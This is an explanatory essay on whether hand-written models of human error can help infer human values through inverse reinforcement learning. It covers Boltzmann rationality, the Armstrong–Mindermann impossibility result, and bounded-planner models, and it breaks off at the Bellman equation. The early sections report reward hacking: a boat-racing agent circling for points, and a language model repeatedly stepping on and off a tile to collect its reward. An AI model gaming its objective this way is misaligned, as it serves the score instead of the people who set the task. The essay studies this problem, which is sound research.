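# Can a hand-written model of human error avoid the specification problem of the utility function?

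## What is a human error model for?

A human error model describes how people's actions depart from those that would best serve their values. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people have, need such a model when they try to infer a person's values from behaviour. Some of what people do reflects what they want, and some comes from haste, habit or bad arithmetic. Designers mostly write the model of these mistakes by hand.

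Researchers became interested in inferring human values because writing them down is difficult. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how good it is for a person. A designer who could write the right one could tell a machine to maximize it. But designers leave things out, and a machine that is good at raising the number will exploit what they left out. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a player scores by hitting targets along the course and earns nothing directly for finishing. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and trained a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error to increase a score) to play. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and hitting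 other boats, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The failure still occurs in newer systems. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of a similar boat race, and GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single tile to collect the tile's reward. This earned it only about 9 of roughly 50 possible points, so it is a weaker case of strong optimisation than the boat in the lagoon.

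*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why leaving a value out of a machine's objective can do harm rather than merely fail to help. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them all. The machine can always raise its score a little further by taking resources from an attribute its objective omits, so if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The paper also proves that the person's utility eventually falls below any level, however low, under two conditions. The omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that gains elsewhere cannot make up for an unlimited loss in one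 attribute. Real problems may not meet these conditions, but where they hold, even a nearly complete list of values offers no protection against a machine that optimises it indefinitely.

### Inferring a reward function from actions

One remedy OpenAI suggested for the boat was learning from demonstrations. Nearly everyone who plays a racing game tries to finish the race, so a system that watched people play could learn the aim that the score had left out, and nobody would have to write it down. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) formalises this idea. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

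The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task that unfolds in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function, which is a utility function that scores single steps. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and here it describes what a person does. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function to find a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the policy, or a sample of the actions it produced, to find the reward function behind it.

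Working backwards in this way requires a view about how the person got from the reward function to the policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this view the behavioural model. The error model is the part of it that covers departures from the best action. Ng and Russell's definition assumes that the behaviour is optimal, so its error model is that people make no errors.

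Most later work allows for some. The commonest choice is Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are exponentially more likely. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total discounted reward that a person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The probability of choosing $a$ is then

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

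The parameter $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choices approach perfection. In between, the person may take any action, but worse mistakes are less likely. The idea is older than IRL. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), models of this family have a long history in psychology and economics, where they are usually explained by assuming that the chooser perceives each option's utility with some noise. A more abstract justification is that if we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within a certain distance of the best available, the Boltzmann distribution assumes the least beyond that, because it has maximum entropy. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan extended the same formula from demonstrations to many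 other kinds of human feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this formula to work inside Bayes' rule. They observed that a typical IRL problem holds too little information for a single answer. If an expert keeps taking an action that may lead to any of three places, the reward could lie in any of the three. So they asked for a probability for each candidate reward function $R$, given the observed actions $D$:

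$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\, P(R)}{P(D)}.$$

The prior $P(R)$ represents what the designer believed about the reward function beforehand. To find the likelihood $P(D \mid R)$, one computes $Q^*$ for a candidate $R$, uses the Boltzmann formula to get the probability of each observed action, and multiplies these probabilities. Multiplying them assumes that the person's policy does not change over time. Candidates gain weight if they make the observed actions probable and lose weight otherwise. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this scheme and refers to Boltzmann rationality as the standard model.

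The observations affect the inferred reward function only through $P(D \mid R)$, the behavioural model, which is somebody's assumption about how people act when they want something.

### What a 73 percent preference is worth

The smallest possible case already shows the dependence. A person chooses between two options, A and B, many times, and picks A 73 percent of the time. With two options the Boltzmann formula reduces to a statement about the logarithm of the odds:

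$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(u_A - u_B).$$

The odds of choosing A over B are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so $u_A - u_B = 1/\beta$. A designer who sets $\beta$ to 1 will conclude that A is better by one unit of utility. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the inferred difference is ten units, and with $\beta$ at 10 it is a tenth of a unit. Observing more of the person's choices would not help, because the choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the difference.

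Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes no decision, so for a single comparison $\beta$ only sets the units. Its value matters when choices made with different degrees of care have to go into one utility function. Suppose the same person picks A over B 73 percent of the time when rushed (log-odds of 1), and C over D 88 percent of the time when at leisure (log-odds of 2). If $\beta$ is 1 throughout, having C instead of D matters twice as much to this person as having A instead of B. If $\beta$ is 0.5 for the rushed choices and 2 for the leisurely ones, the utility differences, which are the log-odds divided by $\beta$, are 2 for A over B and 1 for C over D. A machine that could secure A or C but not both would choose C under the first setting and A under the second, on identical evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports,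 from theory and experiments, that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful. This makes sense, since a model with too high a $\beta$ treats slips as deliberate choices.

The error model can also change the direction of the inferred preference. Boltzmann errors are random noise around the better option, but people also have systematic biases, which push their choices in a predictable direction. Suppose that A sits at eye level on a shop shelf and the designer believes that this position alone adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing it. The equation becomes $1 = \beta(u_A - u_B) + 2$, and with $\beta$ at 1, B is better by one unit even though the person usually chooses A. This result depends on the 2 that the designer added, whether or not the designer is right about the shelf.

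### Imitation and improvement

An accurate model of human error matters little when the aim is to copy a skill. As Skalse and Abate point out, an inferred reward function can then misrepresent the demonstrator's intentions and still be useful. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. But the inferred reward function has to match the person's intentions if the aim is to learn what they want.

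A faithful imitator of the 73 percent chooser picks B 27 percent of the time. A system that infers utilities with the Boltzmann model and then maximises them picks A every time, because the model treats every choice of B as a mistake. The system does better than the person if they were aiming for A and sometimes made mistakes, but if they were choosing dinner and like variety, it removes something they valued. Whether the system improves on the person therefore depends on whether the error model is right to treat the choices of B as mistakes, and the record of choices may be the same either way.

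The alignment researcher Paul Christiano generalized this point with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He grants the designer unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, including how they would answer any question. The task is to find any reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open in general, even though his assumptions remove every difficulty of collecting data or running algorithms. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and emulate experts, so he thinks the problems worth worrying about are those that such progress leaves unsolved.

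The table does not show which actions are good and which are mistakes. Machine learning normally favours the more accurate model, and here the most accurate model possible is the table itself, which the designer already has. A machine that follows the table does exactly what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better, it must depart from the table in the right places, and the table does not identify them. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" of the approach, because by specifying which parts of human behaviour to discard, it also specifies which parts to keep. The designer cannot use predictive accuracy to choose between error models either. Both readings of the shop shelf predict that the person will pick A 73 percent of the time, but they differ on whether A is any good.

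Christiano allows that simple error models work in narrow domains, where people act nearly rationally. He thinks the approach can succeed for driving from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Rohin Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests that imitating people in the harder cases may not be a lasting solution, because systems that outperform people are worth money. If the safe methods stop at human level, somebody will probably use unsafe ones that don't.

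A designer who wants improvement therefore needs an error model. This model cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, because an impossibility result rules out inferring both the mistakes and the utility function without further assumptions. The designer could write the error model by hand, but Shah objects that people are complicated enough for any such model to be misspecified, meaning that the true process is not among those the designer allowed for. He leaves open that a model which is not too far wrong could still lead to good outcomes. The designer now has to list the ways in which a person goes wrong instead of everything a person cares about, and Christiano thinks this is unlikely to be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. It remains unclear whether a nearly right account of human error would be good enough when a nearly right list of values was not.

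## Why must something about human error be assumed?

An observer who knows nothing about how a person plans cannot rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and argued that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem.

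They describe a person as two parts. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality and biases, so it plays the role of the behavioural model. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$, meaning that a person with that planner and reward function would act exactly as $\pi$ describes. As in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the observer already has the complete policy and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

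### Five accounts of one breakfast

Suppose a woman chooses between fruit and cake every morning. She always takes fruit when rested and cake when tired. Most people would guess that she wants fruit and gives in to temptation when tired. In a planner-reward pair that represents this guess, fruit has a reward of 1 and cake has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the better option when she is rested and the worse one when she is tired. The pair predicts her behaviour perfectly.

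Three pairs of planner and reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate also fit her behavior. An indifferent planner returns her actual policy whatever the reward function is, so the reward can be zero everywhere. She then acts from habit and wants nothing. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits if the reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each state and 0 to the alternative, and she then never makes a mistake. An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. It fits if the sign of that same reward function is reversed, and she then gets what she least wants every morning. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also works on the commonsense guess, and implies that she wants cake but fails to take it whenever she is rested.

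| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Always takes the best option | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | Fruit when she is rested, cake when she is tired |
| Always takes the worst option | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | Cake when she is rested, fruit when she is tired |
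| Takes the best when rested, the worst when tired | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Fruit every day |
| Takes the worst when rested, the best when tired | −1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Cake every day |

The five accounts differ only in what they imply a helpful machine should do. They all predict that she will choose fruit on rested mornings and cake on tired ones, so watching her for another year would not show which is right.

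The general proof is hardly longer than the example. For any policy there is an indifferent planner that returns it whatever the reward function, so every reward function is compatible with every policy. The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. The likelihood of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners,

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

and it has no value until somebody supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method supplies it by putting all the probability on the Boltzmann planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

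A machine cannot guarantee low regret by choosing a cautious policy either. Its regret is the value it loses, by the person's true reward function, compared with the best it could have done. The paper uses a theorem about corrupted reward signals by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy, some reward function makes the machine's regret at least half of the worst possible. For example, if the machine serves a breakfast worth −1 when the alternative was worth 1, its regret is 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected regret in the worst case is 1, and no other rule does better. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, thought that this part added little to Everitt's theorem and that the real contribution was the result about simplicity.

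### How this differs from the familiar ambiguity

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew long before this that behaviour does not single out one reward function, even when the planner is fixed. Besides rescaling every reward, one can add a constant to all of them without changing any decision. There is also a less obvious freedom, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, write $\gamma$ for the discount factor, and replace the reward $r$ with

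$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The person now receives a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so no route becomes more attractive than it was, and the behaviour stays the same.

This ambiguity is comparatively mild. Rescaling rewards does not change how they rank outcomes, and an observer can in principle remove the remaining ambiguity by watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments. If the planner is unknown, more environments may not help, because the planner could be anti-rational in all of them.

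Beliefs add a further unknown. A person who takes an umbrella on a dry day may like umbrellas or may expect rain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behaviour as the product of rewards, beliefs and discounting, and notes that nobody can recover all three from behaviour without further restrictions. Fixing one of them makes another easier to recover. For example, if the rules of a game set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the players' choices can reveal their beliefs, given some limits on the form those beliefs take. To infer what people want, the designer must instead assume a model of how they think.

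### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Infinitely many hypotheses fit any body of data, but scientists still choose among them, partly by preferring simple ones. The anti-greedy planner looks contrived, so this preference should rule it out.

To test the idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, called its Kolmogorov complexity and written $K$. Take any compatible pair $(p, R)$. Running $p$ on $R$ gives the policy $\pi$, so a program for the pair needs only a short extra instruction to become a program for the policy. Now go the other way. Given a program for the policy, a few lines turn it into a planner that ignores its input, and one more adds a reward of zero. The greedy pair is nearly as cheap, since it needs a function that returns 1 when an action matches the policy and a loop that finds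 the largest value. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of these additions, then

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest one, so the degenerate pairs are at most a small constant more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs adds about as little complexity, so a sensible account of a person and its exact negative are also nearly equally complex.

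The argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on the constant being small, and program length varies with the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character code "0". The same NIPS reviewer complained that the submitted version put no upper limit on the constant. The paper now restricts the result to "reasonable" languages, meaning those for which the constant seems intuitively low enough. This still leaves some room for the choice of language to matter. A simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so a gap of only 20 bits would mean odds of about a million to one. But the direction of so small a gap would depend on how the language happens to encode planners and minus signs, not on anything about the woman at breakfast, so whoever picked the language would have made the assumption about human error.

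Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal support, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a simplicity prior would favour the wrong answers. A full account of a person's planner would have to give the size of every bias. In anchoring, for instance, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay, and one experiment found this effect with the last digits of people's social security numbers. The planner would need to specify how strong the effect is for each kind of goods, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between people, and in one person from one occasion to the next, so choosing any particular account means adding information that the behaviour does not contain.

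This establishes that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, which must also be enormous. If brains work by something like wanting and planning, the shortest program may already contain both as parts, and separating them would add very little complexity. The conjecture could well be false, but even then simplicity would provide no principled way to choose between the sensible pair and its negative.

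Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length does not rule out the indifferent planner, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows a reward of zero. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex also fails, because one can meet the requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

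### How much has to be assumed

The theorem is compatible with predicting people very well. Armstrong points out in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one is used. The split into planner and reward starts to matter when somebody wants to maximise the reward and discard the planner.

The theorem shows that we must assume more than simplicity, but it does not require a detailed catalogue of human mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few modest assumptions about the planner and reward, data can determine the rest. They regard attempts to learn the planner from data as a promising start.

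Weak assumptions about human error, however, may not let an observer infer much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning the task, and assumes only that they are a no-regret learner, meaning that their average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can then infer only which action the person prefers in each state, and not how much worse the other actions are, because a no-regret learner need not reveal this. Under Boltzmann rationality, the observer can bound the error in the inferred reward function, and the bound depends on how often the learner visits each state. But the paper acknowledges that a perfectly Boltzmann learner would have to know the value of every action exactly, which is an odd thing to assume of someone still learning.

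Since the theorem concerns only behaviour, another possibility is to look inside the person's head. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. She holds a hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. That would work only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents that chance. A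 brain has no labels, so somebody would have to supply the interpretation.

### What people assume about each other

People seem to infer preferences from behaviour all the time. When they see a stranger run after a bus, they know the stranger wants to catch it. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Rohin Shah finds it perplexing that the theorem rules out telling fully rational from fully anti-rational behaviour, since people do this effortlessly. He suggests that people have built-in priors connecting behaviour to preferences. A commenter doubted that anyone could tell a businesswoman who pursues profit from one who tries to make losses and always fails. Shah answered that he would not believe in the second one, because he has a strong prior that people aim at what they want. Another commenter proposed that people understand each other by simulating one another on similar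 brains, which would explain why they do worse with minds unlike their own.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar reply to the objection. Their theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines, so if people largely agree about each other's goals, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not get from observation. This seems right, but agreement does not prove the assumptions correct. Successfully predicting what others will do does not prove it either, since a planner-reward pair and its negative predict equally well.

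The paper's term for such a premise is a normative assumption. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* defines it as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. Because no observation can confirm or refute it, he regards it as part of the definition of the person's reward function, not as a method for discovering one that already existed. A hand-written error model mixes such premises with empirical claims. A designer can check how often the woman takes cake when she is tired, but the claim that taking it is a lapse is a normative assumption.

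Armstrong's first example is the assumption that expressions of regret reveal what a person values. Somebody receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. To an observer with no assumptions, these words are just more behaviour, which an anti-rational speaker could produce whatever they wanted. If regret is informative, the person prefers the sword. It is still possible, though strange, that they want to lie about this and botch the lie. But if the person can also act to improve their chances of getting the sword, and in many variations of the situation does what would get them the thing they say they want, a planner that is anti-rational in everything no longer fits. Somebody with such a planner who wanted the sword would act to avoid getting it. The botched lie now requires a planner that is rational in action and anti-rational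 in speech. This mixed planner is more complicated than a fully rational one, so a preference for simpler explanations begins to help. The assumption about regret fails in obvious cases, such as when somebody thanks a relative for a disappointing present, and a designer who listed all the exceptions would be back to writing a complicated theory of human behaviour.

The other example, from a companion *Normative assumptions* post, concerns which influences on a choice ought to count. People offer less for a product after hearing a low random number, and almost everyone calls this a bias. If the buyer instead offers less because the seller insulted them in front of an audience, Armstrong considers this perfectly rational, although the change in the offer could be the same. The judgments differ because of the view that public humiliation bears on what people care about and random numbers do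 not. He accepts that other people and cultures would draw such lines differently.

### What stays unknown when the planner is fixed

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start from nearly the opposite position. To study how to predict AI systems, they assume that the agent chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to its internal model of cause and effect. They also assume that it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the results of each decision are correct in the environment where it has been observed. Finally, they assume that observers can see the utility it receives. This leaves nothing about error or values to infer, yet observers may still be unable to tell what the agent will do in a new environment.

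A medical AI must choose between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. It has learned exactly how patients fare under each treatment, but now it meets patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. Only 40 percent of patients in the original data had that level, and the data cannot show how the other 60 percent would have fared with it. The paper constructs two causal models that match on everything in the data but differ in their predictions for patients on the second drug. Treatment 1 has an expected utility of 0.8 and treatment 0 has 0.2 under one model, while the values are 0.4 and 0.8 under the other. An observer does not know which model the AI has, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

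The past behaviour does narrow the range. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the advantage the AI assigns to treatment 1 could have been anything from −1 to 1, and the data confine it to between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases the range excludes zero, so the observer can rule out a decision. This is more likely if the new condition was already common in the old data. But if the AI learns only that some part of its environment has changed, not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any decision.

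These limits differ in kind from those in the 2018 theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict everything the person does and still not know what they want. Bellot's observer already knows the agent's goals but cannot predict its behaviour. More data would help Bellot's observer because the rival causal models imply different observable behaviour. The bounds tighten when the agent is grounded in several environments.

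The two problems arise together when Bellot and colleagues drop the assumption that the observer can see the utility. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If the observer knows that the AI's notion agrees with the measurement at least 90 percent of the time when the measurement indicates health, the observer can still infer something about the AI's next decision. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the advantage of either treatment could again be anything from −1 to 1.

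## What do hand-written error models look like, and how much do they help?

A hand-written error model is usually a small program that simulates a person. It takes a utility function and a flaw, such as impatience or short-sighted planning, and returns the actions that someone with both would take. The designer then uses Bayes' rule to work back from a person's observed actions, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method, but infers the flaw together with the utility function.

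It is hard to check whether a hand-written error model improves the inferred values, because researchers don't know a real person's true reward function. They know it only when they simulate the person and write the reward function themselves. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulated people, or from comparing a program's guesses with those of human onlookers, who may also be wrong.

### Temptation and false beliefs

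Someone who smokes every day may regret each cigarette and wish to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random noise can predict this person's behavior very well and still conclude that they value smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give this example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to explain why they model two systematic flaws: false beliefs and a tendency to abandon plans.

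They model abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, a model from psychology that economists also use to explain procrastination. It divides the value of an outcome $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. If $k = 1$ and each step is a day, a person prefers \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow, because the \$110 is discounted to \$55. The same person prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are about 3.44 and 3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the \$100. Ordinary exponential discounting never produces such a reversal, because each day of delay reduces every value by the same factor.

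The discount curve does not settle how a person plans, since that also depends on whether they foresee their own change of mind. Evans and colleagues write the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, viewed from $d$ steps away, as

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is what the person expects to do there. A naive planner predicts $a'$ as if the later self would still discount from today's standpoint, at delay $d+1$. A sophisticated planner predicts it at delay 0, which is how the later self will actually see the choice. Both then choose by the Boltzmann formula, so the model includes random slips as well.

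In the paper's main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut store and she goes in there instead. Another branch of the same store was closer to where she started, so her walk makes little sense even if she wanted donuts all along. Naive planning explains it. Suppose $k$ is 1, the cafe is worth 10 and donuts are worth 4. The cafe is six steps away, the store on the route is four and the other branch is three. At the start, the cafe has a discounted value of 10/7, or about 1.4, and the nearer branch has a value of 1, so Alice sets off for the cafe. When she reaches the door of the store on the route, donuts are worth their full 4 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth about 3.3, so she goes in.

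Beth has the same tastes but is a sophisticated planner. She foresees that she would end up with donuts if she took the direct route, and when she sets out, these are worth only 0.8 to her. Reaching the cafe by an eight-step detour that avoids the store is worth about 1.1, so she takes the detour.

An observer can use this model to infer a lot from Alice's single walk. If $k$ is 1 and the donuts are worth 4, the cafe must be worth more than 7, or she would have gone to the nearer branch, and less than 12, or she would have walked past the donuts. If $k$ is 0.1, no value for the cafe explains the walk, so the observer would have to attribute it to noise. Evans and colleagues' program infers the utilities, the beliefs, $k$, the amount of noise and the type of planner together, starting from uniform priors over a bounded range for each. It finds the same kind of balance between impatience and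 the value of the cafe.

A detour has more possible explanations when the observer does not know what the walker believes. Beth's detour leads past a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The program allows for both explanations, and the more likely it is that she thought the shop was open, the higher the utility it gives to noodles.

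In a third example, the walker eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The model with time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the cafe, because the walker took Beth's detour to get there and the donuts can be explained as lapses.

The researchers then asked people about the same walks. A group of 120 participants who had already seen the walker choose the cafe twice gave their highest ratings to giving in to temptation as the explanation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation for Beth's. Participants without that history more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference. The program also ranked temptation lower without the history, because giving in explains the walk only for a narrow range of utilities. In the example with three lunches, 54 percent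 of 50 participants inferred a preference for the cafe. The paper presents this as agreement with the model's 0.59, but the margin of error is 7 points either way, so the true share could be below half. The result still suggests that many people don't simply count choices, because counting would have favoured donuts.

These experiments test whether the program interprets behaviour as people do. The walkers are fictional, so they have no real preferences to discover. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a page about the project, describes a plan to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare the results with people's own judgements of their preferences. This would be a stronger test, though it relies on people reporting their preferences accurately.

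The model also contains a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. Its output for Alice's preference is the undiscounted utility, so her view from a distance counts as her real view and her view at the door of the donut store counts as a lapse. An error model that gave priority to her view at the door would fit the same walk but lead to recommending donuts.

### Plans that stop too early

People also make mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead. For example, someone can lock themselves out of the house without wanting to be outside. Boltzmann rationality handles such cases badly because it assumes that people plan without error and make mistakes only when choosing an action.

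Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the mistake in the planning instead. Their simulated agent draws a random search budget $\eta$, the largest number of future states it will examine before it acts. It then explores possible futures, favouring those that look cheap. The chance of exploring state $s$ next, on the way to goal $g$, is proportional to

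$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s,g)}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting to $s$, $h(s,g)$ is a rough guess at the distance that remains, and $\gamma$ sets how random the search is (it is not the discount factor here). When the budget runs out, the agent follows its partial plan to the last state it examined. There it draws a new budget and plans again.

Suppose an agent in a maze wants a red gem behind two locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. The agent has one key and could collect two more first, but its rough estimate of distance ignores doors, so opening the first door looks like progress. If its search budget runs out before the search reaches the second door, the agent uses its key and gets stuck. An observer with this model can explain the failure by a small budget and still infer that the agent wanted the red gem. An observer with the Boltzmann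 model sees that opening the door put the red gem out of reach, which would be a very bad mistake for an agent that wanted it, and so shifts probability to another gem.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed this maze to people, who recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door, even though they could see that the agent would fail. The search-budget model also inferred the red gem at that point. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the red gem's probability and raised that of a yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without keys.

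In this version of the model, the agent also has a small probability of carrying out an action it did not plan, or of temporarily confusing its goal with a similar one. In a second task, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and in one case it builds "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People guess "pear" once the four letters are in the stack. The Boltzmann model assigns a higher probability to "reap", because turning "paer" into "reap" takes fewer moves.

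Across 16 sequences in each task, the full model's estimates correlated with people's average guesses at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than for any simpler version. Alanqary and colleagues had chosen each model's parameters to maximise this correlation, but the full model's advantage held for most other settings. However, models with only action noise did slightly better on maze sequences where the agent took just a few false steps. The Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the agent could undo them in one or two moves, which made them look much like slips. The detailed planner seems to help most when a mistake is large or irreversible.

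The comparison with human onlookers, like the lunches, concerns how people read behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could also measure accuracy, because each agent had been given a known goal. They tested how often their search-budget method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a sequence. In the maze, with three possible goals, it did so 74 percent of the time, while ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning managed 33 percent, the same as guessing. Much of this gap arose because the ordinary method needs more computation. It has to work out the value of every state in advance, and its calculation failed to converge. When the researchers told it beforehand which states the agent would visit, it reached 80 percent. But after only a quarter of the sequence, the search-budget method was still well ahead, at 74 percent to 44.

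The test sequences with mistakes came from the same planner that the inference method assumed, which favours the method. When the researchers generated behaviour in other ways, accuracy usually changed little, but it fell sharply in a few cases. In the block task, it dropped from 87 to 43 percent when the simulated agent used a cruder estimate of distance than the method assumed, though such erratic behaviour would be hard for any method to interpret. Five people also played both tasks, and the method identified their goals 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent with the blocks. These results are encouraging for real human planning, but the method chose from only three gems or five words, and such a short list of candidate goals removes most of the difficulty of learning what somebody values.

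Somebody also has to write by hand the planner's list of goals, its rough estimate of distance and the kinds of confusion that can occur, such as scrambled letters. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) still uses a planner with a limited search budget. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) configured its planners separately for each domain to make them fast and reliable, and found that too low a budget made the estimated values of actions unstable.

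The observer can also treat the budget itself as unknown and infer it, as in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023). In its example, an agent goes for a blue star when the route to an orange one takes a lot of planning to find. If the agent goes for the orange star when the route is easy to find, the observer can conclude that it prefers orange and has a limited budget. If the observer saw only the hard case, a preference for blue would explain the agent's choice equally well.

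### One equation and eight biases

Impatience and short search are two flaws out of many, and each of these papers built its own machinery for the ones it chose. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wanted to compare many biases on equal terms, so they wrote each one as a change to the same equation. The Bellman update computes how much future reward a person can expect from each state. It starts from a guess $V_0$ and improves it repeatedly:

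$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr].$$

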